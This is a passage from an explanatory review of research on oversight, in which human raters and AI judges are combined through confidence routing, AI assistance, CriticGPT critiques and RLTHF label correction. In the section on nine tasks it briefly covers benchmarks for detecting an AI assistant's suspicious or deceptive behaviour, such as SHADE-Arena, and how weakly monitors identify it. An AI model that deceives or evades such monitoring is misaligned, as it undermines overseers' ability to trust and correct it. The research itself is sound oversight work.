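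The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the AI's label, and the share of runs with that verdict became the AI's confidence. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the label is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5. The confidence was fairly well calibrated, so the AI was right more often when more of its runs agreed.

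The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They completed a short tutorial and a quiz and could search the web, but they were not professional fact-checkers. They could also answer that a sentence needed no checking, which the researchers counted as an error. This may make the raters look slightly less accurate than they were.

### What routing gained

The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence. An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote.

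On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest (0.62 or less), the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers used the human label for these sentences and the AI's label for the other 1,638.

A short formula gives the gain. Routing leaves the AI's labels on the other sentences unchanged, so only the routed sentences can affect accuracy:

gain = s × (H − A)

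Here s is the share of items that go to people, H is people's accuracy on those items, and A is the AI's accuracy on the same items. In this study, s is 280 / 1,918, or 14.6%, and H − A is 10.8 percentage points. The gain is 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Sending people the same number of randomly chosen sentences would have lowered accuracy by about one point, because people are less accurate than the AI overall. The whole gain therefore depends on using the AI's confidence to choose which sentences people check.

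People corrected about 30 more labels than they made wrong. Each sentence received five or six ratings. At the pace of a later experiment, about 14 ratings an hour, each net correction would have taken nearly four hours of work. Xu and colleagues found even smaller gains on a wider range of tasks.

Routing could not have raised accuracy much further here, because the AI was confident in many of its mistakes. It got about 236 sentences wrong, and roughly 125 of those were among the 1,638 that people never saw. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

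By the same formula, raising the threshold helps as long as people are more accurate than the AI on the next few sentences routed to them, even if their average lead over all routed sentences is shrinking. If people are right on about 70% of difficult sentences and the AI is well calibrated, the best threshold should be near 0.7. In the study's later experiments, the best thresholds ranged from 0.62 to 0.72.

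### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave the best result on the 1,918 sentences, then reported accuracy on those same sentences. They list this as a limitation. Keeping the best of many thresholds favours one that happens to suit these sentences, so the 1.6-point gain is probably somewhat too high.

The original gain was also uncertain. If people and the AI make independent mistakes on the 280 sentences, the 10.8-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true gain could be from 0.4 to 2.7 points. That range doesn't account for the choice of threshold.

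Later data suggest that the exact threshold mattered little. When the researchers collected new human ratings for all the sentences, routing at 0.62 gave 90.3% and routing at 0.7 gave 90.4%, both well above the AI alone. This is only a partial test, because it reused the same sentences and AI answers.

A threshold that meets its target on one set of preference pairs can miss it on new ones. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) wanted an LLM judge to match people on at least 90% of the pairs it labelled. They picked the threshold that just met this target on 500 pairs and applied it to others. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the threshold met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

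Jung and colleagues allow for chance when they choose a threshold. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 9 of the 100 pairs above some threshold. The observed error rate is 9%, but a true rate of almost 14% would produce a result this good one time in ten. They accept a threshold only if this upper estimate is below 10%. With this rule and a sequence of three judges, from cheap to expensive, they met the target in 90.8% of splits. The judges labelled 55.7% of the pairs and left the rest undecided.

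*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a smaller margin. For an error limit of 10%, a threshold that accepts 200 labels may include at most 19 errors, rather than 20. This controls the average error rate over many datasets, whereas Jung and colleagues' rule also limits the chance of missing the target on a given dataset. On new pairs from one benchmark, the error rates of two small judges reached 11.6% and 12.4% without the margin but stayed just under 10% with it.

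Neither guarantee holds if the new pairs differ from those used to set the threshold. A developer who moves to a new subject or a new model needs fresh human labels to check the threshold.

Keeping errors below 10% can also leave people with a lot of work. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, the four judges in *SCOPE* could label only 43% to 58% of them within that limit. These judges were open models released in 2024, and stronger ones would probably label more.

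### How well confidence works on preference pairs

Jain and colleagues measured confidence by how often the AI agreed with itself. The same measure has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran judges ten times on each human-labelled preference pair. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.5 percentage points for Qwen 32B, but 22 for Llama 70B and 32 for Llama Scout.

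A small model trained to predict from a judge's internal activations whether the judge's choice was correct gave better results. It reduced the gap to about 5 points for Llama 70B and 6 for Llama Scout, although for Qwen it did slightly worse than repeated runs. The method requires access to the judge's internals, which companies do not usually give to users of their commercial models.

Agreement between runs can also be highest when a model is repeating a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 runs per question on difficult science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed in 77% of cases, but the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often (62% of cases), and its shared answer was then wrong less often (36%), although the two models had similar overall accuracy.

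The fact-checking AI may have avoided this problem because it ran new web searches each time. Different searches can turn up conflicting evidence, whereas a model answering from memory may repeat the same mistake 50 times. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Asking a judge how sure it is works even worse. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, the judges' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct choices from wrong ones. *SCOPE*'s own method averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Google did with PaLM 2. With this method, a correct choice had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

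Checking both orders matters because a model can give contradictory answers with high confidence in each. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested models on which of two documents better answered a search query. In about three quarters of the cases where swapping the documents changed a model's choice, its confidence was above 0.95 both times. Average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong choices.

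Routing does not require perfect calibration. If a judge overstates its confidence by 20 points on every pair, a developer can check a labelled sample and set a higher threshold.

For preference pairs, Jung and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to abstain on the pairs that people also considered subjective. If a judge is unsure whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, asking one person gives a definite label, but the next person might choose differently. A developer would need several human labels to learn how opinion is divided, or could leave such pairs out.

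In *Human-AI complementarity: a goal for amplified oversight*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, but they accept that a hurried rater can misjudge what those values imply. In the gain formula, H should therefore be the rate at which one person's label matches a more careful standard, such as the majority label from several other people. Setting H to 100% on the grounds that people cannot be wrong about their own preferences would exaggerate the gain.

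### What to show the people who take the hard cases

The AI had already researched each sentence before it went to a person, so Jain and colleagues tested whether its work could help. They ran one experiment without assistance and nine with different parts of the AI's output, each with about 72 people who took part in no other version. The parts were:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries, with links and short extracts.
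- **Evidence:** the quotations it selected from those results.
- **Reasoning:** its explanation of whether each claim was true.
- **Judgments:** its verdict on the sentence, with or without verdicts on the claims.
- **Confidence:** the share of runs that agreed, shown as a percentage and as low, medium or high.

One version was a debate, with one report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Every version warned people that the AI could be wrong.

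Only search results with evidence made people significantly more accurate on the 280 sentences. The table compares this assistance with no assistance and with a fuller version. The 45% figure is an estimate from the other numbers.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
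| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 67.3% is for individual people, which is why it is lower than the 71.3% that the majority vote reached on the same sentences in the first experiment.

People over-relied on the fuller version, accepting the AI's advice when it was wrong. Compared with having no help, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, the losses cancelled most of the gains. Adding the confidence score did not solve the problem, and showing only the verdict and confidence score also caused significant over-reliance.

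Showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict seems to have worked because it saved them searching but left them to draw the conclusion. If the AI finds the right page but draws the wrong conclusion from it, a person who sees only the quotation can still get the answer right.

Routing makes over-reliance on the AI more harmful, because people receive only the sentences where it is least reliable. A developer should therefore test assistance on those sentences. If the researchers had tested it on a random sample, the AI would have been right on nearly nine in ten sentences and its verdict would have looked much more helpful.

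The debate did not cause over-reliance, but it did not improve accuracy either. People who saw it judged 64.9% of sentences correctly, slightly but not significantly fewer than people with no help. They may have ignored it because it had twice as much text as the next longest version. The researchers also note that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

Offering some raters double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. Among raters without AI assistance, the offer raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still made mistakes by following it.

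Other fact-checking studies support showing evidence rather than conclusions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowd workers checked claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Workers with explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not significantly improve on the search engine. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checked AI answers faster with relevant passages than with a full document, at comparable quality. A model's explanations led them to trust it too much.

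But explanations can help on other tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the model's explanations were right on 72.5% of questions, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The group that saw explanations also recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, the highest rate among the four kinds of support tested.

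The difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument. Checking a claim about vitamin C requires outside information, so a fluent explanation is harder to fault. Choosing between two chatbot answers could resemble either task. People can check whether an answer follows the instructions by reading it, but they can't check whether a medical claim is true that way.

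People can also benefit from AI advice even if they sometimes rely on it too much. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used a list of legal requirements to check court cases in which the defendant had not responded. Without help, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but with its recommendations they were more accurate than it on most. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but followed some.

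### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues got their highest figure, 91.3%, by combining routing with assistance. They again used a threshold of 0.62, and took the human labels from majority votes in another experiment, where 264 people saw the AI's search results and evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, 24 points above the AI. By the gain formula, this adds 0.146 × 24 = 3.5 points.

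The researchers compare the 91.3% with the 89.3% from unassisted people, and the difference is statistically significant. But many of the assisted raters also had more practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, while the assisted experiment was open to everyone who had taken part since.

A final round tested assisted and unassisted people at about the same time, all from the same pool, which was more experienced by then. The table gives overall accuracy with majority votes and a threshold of 0.62.

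| Comparison | Routing to unassisted people | Routing to people with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, run at different times | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Final round | 90.3% | 90.5% |

The benefit of evidence shrank from two points to 0.2 points, which is not significant. Both figures in the final round are based on fewer ratings per sentence, which may be why even the assisted result is below 91.3%. The 91.3% therefore fairly measures what the full system achieved with those raters, but it is weak evidence that the assistance caused the improvement.

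Unassisted raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences had improved from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% that raters had reached earlier when shown evidence. The researchers attribute this improvement to practice, although less accurate raters may also have stopped taking part. Showing these raters the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A wrong verdict does more harm when the rater would have been right without help.

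Routing became more useful as people improved. Without any assistance, it now added 2.6 points to the AI's accuracy, compared with 1.6 in the first experiment. A better AI rater would make routing less useful unless people were still more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a 2024 model, so the study cannot show whether that lead persists with current models. Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind to continue the work at a nonprofit. In *Sampura Research: human-AI complementarity for alignment*, they say they will begin by building better judges that combine people and AI.

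### CriticGPT: help with finding errors in code

OpenAI had tried a more direct form of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. They wanted to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for RLHF, because its mistakes were becoming harder to spot.

Training a critic requires code with known errors. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew which bugs the critiques should mention. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

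In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT found that a user could get around the check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way.

CriticGPT alone caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The contractors wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes did not know the relevant software library.

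Contractors producing the combined version started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), another contractor preferred the result to an unassisted person's critique more than 60% of the time. People using CriticGPT found more of the serious problems than people working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone.

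But the team was no more thorough than the model alone. This may be because people often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting comments can remove false alarms, but it cannot find bugs that the model missed. The team also still reported more invented bugs than people working without the model, so some of the model's false alarms got through.

This result differs from the one in fact-checking, where people were more accurate than the AI on the cases they received. OpenAI's contractors reviewed code whether or not CriticGPT was likely to be right about it, and OpenAI did not look for a group of programs on which people alone would have found more than the model.

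Critiques also changed how people rated finished answers. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

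Many of the extra problems were probably real, but contractors may have reported some because they relied too much on the critiques. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that did not exist. A critique, like the verdicts that misled people in the fact-checking study, is a conclusion rather than evidence. Code is easier to check because a contractor can run it, but most of these answers were not code.

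OpenAI planned to use such critics when collecting preference labels, but the experiments did not include training a new model on the assisted labels. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but say it might not, because everyone who works from the same critic may miss the same bug or accept the same false alarm, whereas unassisted people miss different things. The critic could then replace random errors in the labels with systematic ones.

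## Routing by confidence tested on a wider range of tasks

In fact-checking, sending the AI's least certain sentences to people raised accuracy by 1.6 points. In a May 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues, a team led by Jain, tried the same approach on a much wider range of questions and gained 0.4 points, or four extra right answers in 952. A larger study, also led by Jain, followed in October. The two studies suggest that the fact-checking gain was not typical, which matters to developers who want to route preference pairs by confidence.

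### People and GPT-5-mini on nine tasks

The 1,886 questions came from nine existing collections. In three of them, the task was to read a conversation with an AI assistant, or a record of its work, and decide whether the assistant had behaved suspiciously.

GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged the confidence of the runs that gave that answer. They also recruited 420 people through Prolific and collected three to five human answers per question. These raters had experience evaluating AI output and could search the web, but were not experts in the subjects.

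This time, the researchers set thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 60%. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

| Task (collection) | Test items | Human majority | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 180 | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Facts that need a web search (FACTS Search) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
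| Puzzles, logic and humour (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Specialist academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Suspicious behaviour (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Suspicious behaviour (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Suspicious behaviour (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All except SimpleQA | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% |

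The researchers left SimpleQA out of the routing tests because the model made almost no mistakes on it. People beat the model on only one task, by one item out of 60. People and the model both did badly on SHADE-Arena. About two thirds of its records contain deception, so always answering "suspicious" would probably have scored higher than either.

### Why routing gained only four items

Xu and colleagues tested three routing rules on all 952 items. The simplest used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Another also required the humans' confidence to exceed a separate threshold, and the third required the humans to be more confident than the model. The two stricter rules reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. Three of the four additional correct answers came from the web-search questions and one from graduate-level science. Accuracy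 on the suspicious-behaviour tasks did not change.

One obstacle was the model's 19-point lead over people, which meant that the best thresholds kept the model's answer on 93% to 99% of items. By the gain formula from the fact-checking study, sending 7% of items to people adds 0.4 points only if they are about six points more accurate than the model on those items.

People also had few chances to help, because the human majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The model was right and the majority wrong on about 28%, so when exactly one of them was right, it was the model about three times out of four.

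The model's confidence did not reliably identify which items people should label instead. On the 122 test items where it was least confident, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%, so giving people all these items would have lowered accuracy. People could correct the model more often on these items than overall (16% compared with 8.9%), but using their labels would have corrected 19 errors and introduced 22.

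On the suspicious-behaviour tasks, confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tested 19 ways of calculating it and 20 recalibrated versions. The best of these scored a right answer above a wrong one about 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Better calibration can't fix this. A model that reports 77% confidence on every item and is right on 77% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which items to send to a person.

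This is a pity, because people and the model tended to notice different things on two of these tasks. People were better at spotting social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and small departures from instructions.

### Showing people the model's two best answers

The researchers also tested two ways of helping raters with the questions where the model was least confident. In one, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test items, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

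Most of the improvement came on the 46 items that the model answered correctly, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76 items, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Raters adopted 77% of the model's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly more sceptical of its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues read the individual questions and concluded that suggestions help when they make an answer easier to check. For example, a reader who missed a detail in a long story can go back and find it once a suggested answer indicates what to look for. Suggestions do harm when checking them takes as much work as solving the problem, as with a long nested logical expression, because people may accept a wrong answer to save effort. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

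The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers took majority votes, with accuracy rising only from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four items. People who have read the same two suggestions probably make more of the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove. Although people had become more accurate, the best score that perfect routing between them and the model could reach on these items fell slightly, from 53.3% to 51.6%.

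### Splitting a question into parts

In the other version, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine parts and answered them. The rater had to answer any part where the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows accuracy on the same 122 items, with human answers decided by majority vote.

| Task | Items | People alone | Question split into parts | Model alone |
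|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-search facts | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Specialist academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Puzzles, logic and humour | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Suspicious behaviour (three collections) | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

Splitting worked best on questions that link several facts, because a person can look up each fact separately. The improvement on long stories is less impressive because the model handled 99.5% of the parts, so people contributed very little to the result.

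The science questions often required someone to consider several technical constraints together. On some of them, the model answered every part confidently, passed nothing to a person, and reached the wrong conclusion. On the suspicious-behaviour items, it split the topic of the conversation into smaller questions and left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. For example, it turned a chat about gardening into a set of questions about gardening.

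Judging which of two responses is better could go wrong in the same way, because a list of checks on facts and formatting can leave out whether the response met the user's need.

### A gain too small to measure

The study was much too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting one, barely above a standard test's 5% false-positive rate. They had planned for at least 1,500 items, based on the larger gain in fact-checking, but setting aside 40% for thresholds left only 952. The result rules out a large benefit from these rules on these tasks, but not a small one.

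GPT-5-mini was a modest model even in 2025. Experts might have corrected far more of its science answers than lay raters did. All the questions had known answers, and many came from public benchmarks that may have been in the model's training data. None involved stating a preference between two responses.

Raters could consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so some of the "human" mistakes may have come from a language model. In the graduate-level science questions, the correct option was always listed first, which could have helped anyone who noticed.

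### A larger test that included preference pairs

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 items and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They chose tasks on which a model had scored below 70% in a preliminary test, so people and models were more evenly matched. The majority vote of three human raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On another 12.7%, the human majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so perfect routing between them would have reached 78.0%.

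The researchers tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. One pairing, unassisted people with Sonnet, did raise overall accuracy on the 3,163 test items, from 67.0% to 68.0%, and almost all of the gain came from factual and cultural questions.

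The collection included 800 preference pairs, each labelled by the person who took part in the original conversation. On the 412 test pairs, the majority vote of three other people matched that person's choice 46.1% of the time, and Sonnet matched it 53.4% of the time, both close to guessing. No routing rule that paired people with Sonnet beat Sonnet alone. The human raters did not see the earlier parts of the conversation, which may explain why they did so badly.

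Perfect routing would have reached 70.4% on these pairs, but this doesn't show that people and Sonnet have different strengths. If two annotators each toss a coin, at least one is right 75% of the time. When there are only two possible answers, lucky guesses can make the potential gain from routing look large, even though no router can exploit them.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by content. They turned the patterns from Xu and colleagues' study into written rules, such as sending questions about social manipulation to people, and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them. The rules did not carry over to the new set of tasks. The combination scored 1.1 points below the model alone, a difference that could be chance.

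Assistance again made people's errors more like the model's. Raters saw up to three suggested answers in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of the human majority fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. Because the order was random, a preference for the first answer on the screen can't explain the drop. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the versions, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

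### Whether people will still have something to add

People can correct only the answers that a model gets wrong, so they can contribute less as the model improves. On the short factual questions, correcting GPT-5-mini's mistakes could add at most 1.7 points. In Shi and colleagues' study, people were right and the model was wrong on 10% of the web-search questions for Sonnet, which scored 81.2%, and on 4% for Gemini, which scored 89.2%. The overall share rose from 8.9% in the first study to 12.7% in the second, but Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for models, so the rise is not evidence that people contribute more as models improve.

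Jain still thinks the approach is worth pursuing, and left Google DeepMind in May 2026 to co-found Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob. The nonprofit has about $11 million in funding and pledges. It plans to rank its combined judges against people alone and AI alone. Sampura expects people to keep complementary strengths for many years, even as AI matches or exceeds them on most tasks. It argues that researchers often replace human judges with language models to make experiments faster and cheaper, and that this wastes human strengths.

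The October study gives this argument some support. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. On seven of the eight tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than they were overall. A developer checking Sonnet's answers might therefore learn more from people than from Gemini, provided a router could identify when to use their answers.

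Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values. This is a good reason to keep consulting people, but on the preference pairs, three strangers did no better than Sonnet at guessing what another person had preferred. In reply to a critic, Jain and colleagues accepted that AI could become good enough at predicting people's values to change how much people need to be involved.

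One reader of Sampura's announcement also pointed out that reasonable people disagree about matters such as cultural bias, so a ranking of judges needs a defensible way to decide who is right. The reader asked how Sampura would stop its judges from learning to score well on a flawed measure, which is the problem Sampura wants to solve in other AI systems.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to general benchmarks and wants tests designed for particular uses, according to *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. The failure of the content rules on new tasks supports her view. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may eventually prove the best judge of AI, but they don't want to assume so before testing what people can contribute.

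## RLTHF: people correct the labels a reward model finds suspect

Routing by confidence gained little because LLM judges often give wrong labels high confidence. *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to find doubtful labels instead. An LLM judge labels every pair, a reward model is trained on those labels, and people check the pairs where the reward model's scores contradict the label.

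The team, mostly at Microsoft, reports that 6% to 7% of the human labels were enough to match or beat full human labelling. That result depends on human labels the researchers had already cleaned with another reward model.

### How the procedure sorts the labels

GPT-4o first labels every pair, using a short description of the task and some criteria for a good response. The researchers then use these labels to train a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

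A reward model's scores can contradict a label it was trained on because the model fits one general pattern to all the pairs. If most labels favour answers that follow the user's instructions, a single label favouring an answer that doesn't has little influence, and the model may still give that answer the lower score.

For each pair, the reward gap is the score of the response GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other one. A large positive gap means the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and a negative gap means it disagrees. Sorting the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest gives a falling curve with three important points:

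- The elbow is a bend near the top. GPT-4o's labels above it are mostly right.
- The knee is a bend near the bottom. Labels below it are much less reliable.
- The reflection point is where the gap is the same size as at the elbow but negative. If the elbow is at +2, the reflection point is at −2.

The procedure flips the labels beyond the reflection point without human review. People label the pairs between the reflection point and the knee, starting from the reflection point.

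The researchers then train a new reward model on a cleaner set, made up of the human-labelled pairs, the pairs above the elbow, and some of those between the elbow and the knee. The back-off ratio determines how many pairs nearest the knee to leave out. It is 60% for the first three rounds and falls to 10% by the sixth. Each human label appears four times in the training set so that the far more numerous GPT-4o labels don't outweigh it. The new reward model then ranks all the pairs again to start the next round.

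### One round on ten pairs

In this invented example, GPT-4o has labelled seven of ten pairs correctly, and the budget covers two human labels. The 60% back-off ratio applies to the five pairs after the elbow, down to and including the knee.

| Pair | Reward gap | GPT-4o's label | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | Right | Kept |
| 2 | 2.0 (elbow) | Right | Kept |
| 3 | 1.7 | Right | Kept |
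| 4 | 1.5 | Right | Kept |
| 5 | 1.3 | Right | Left out of the next round's training |
| 6 | 1.1 | Wrong | Left out of the next round's training |
| 7 | 0.9 (knee) | Right | Left out of the next round's training |
| 8 | −0.3 | Right | A person confirms it |
| 9 | −1.4 | Wrong | A person corrects it |
| 10 | −2.6 | Wrong | Flipped automatically |

Nine labels are now correct. The next training set contains pairs 1 to 4 once each and pairs 8 and 9 four times each, for a total of 12 entries. The example leaves out the flipped pair because the paper doesn't specify whether flipped pairs join the next training set.

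Pair 6 is still mislabeled, but it may be caught in the next round. Suppose GPT-4o made the same mistake on pairs 6 and 9, choosing a fluent answer to a question the user hadn't asked. Training on the four copies of the corrected pair 9 teaches the new reward model to score such answers lower. The gap for pair 6 might then fall from 1.1 to −0.8, which would put it among the pairs that people check.

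This works only for errors that go against the general pattern of the labels. If GPT-4o wrongly prefers the longer answer in 95 of 100 similar pairs, only the 5 right labels look suspect, and the procedure could even flip them. As a safeguard, people check some of the top-ranked pairs before the first round, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data and could easily miss a bias that affects only some kinds of prompt.

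A later method, *Targeting Misalignment*, collects feedback on cases where the reward model conflicts with the language model being trained, on the theory that both lack sufficient knowledge of those cases. Selecting cases this way would also miss a bias that both models share.

### Accuracy with a small share of the human labels

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on two datasets that Google's study had also used: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 161,000 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs) and TL;DR (OpenAI's 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries). When the procedure called for a human label, the researchers used the one already in the dataset rather than collecting a new one.

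They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model, with 6% of the human labels (about 9,700). On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% (about 6,500). New reward models trained on the fully relabelled datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

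People labelled 6% of the whole dataset, but all those labels came from one quarter of it, so they labelled about 24% of the pairs in that quarter. That is nearly as many as GPT-4o would have got wrong there. Much of the saving therefore came from using the reward model to apply those corrections to the other three quarters.

For comparison, the researchers added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. With human labels on 6% of the pairs, RLTHF improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection did on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that random selection gained only about one point on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR. Such small gains are expected, because if GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of all pairs, checking a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of the labels.

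But choosing suspect pairs was not enough by itself. The next table shows accuracy after five rounds when the weaker GPT-4o mini supplied the first labels.

| Version of the procedure | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels without repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full procedure | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and back-off, human labels on suspect pairs raised accuracy by only about one point, about as much as labels on random pairs did. The researchers don't report a test of random selection with repetition and back-off, so it is unclear how much of RLTHF's advantage comes from its choice of pairs.

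Using each human label eight times worked less well than using it four times, probably because the reward model overfit to a few examples. Collecting the labels over several rounds instead of all at once raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points. The researchers suggest two batches, since smaller batches brought no clear benefit.

The choice of first labeller mattered little once human labels were added. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR. With 10% of the human labels, it was 0.4 points behind on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points ahead on TL;DR.

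### The models trained on the corrected labels

The researchers next used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model's response.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
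| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF scored 2.4 points higher than full human labelling on HH-RLHF and 2.1 points higher on TL;DR. The margin of error on such a difference is about 2.2 points if the two scores are independent, so the evidence that RLTHF is better is weak. Its lead of almost nine points over GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF is much more convincing.

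A dataset with some human labels could beat one with only human labels because the final reward model relabels every pair by the same standard, which removes some of the random mistakes in human labels. The researchers credit the back-off step, which keeps many doubtful pairs out of the reward model's training.

### Where the "human" labels came from

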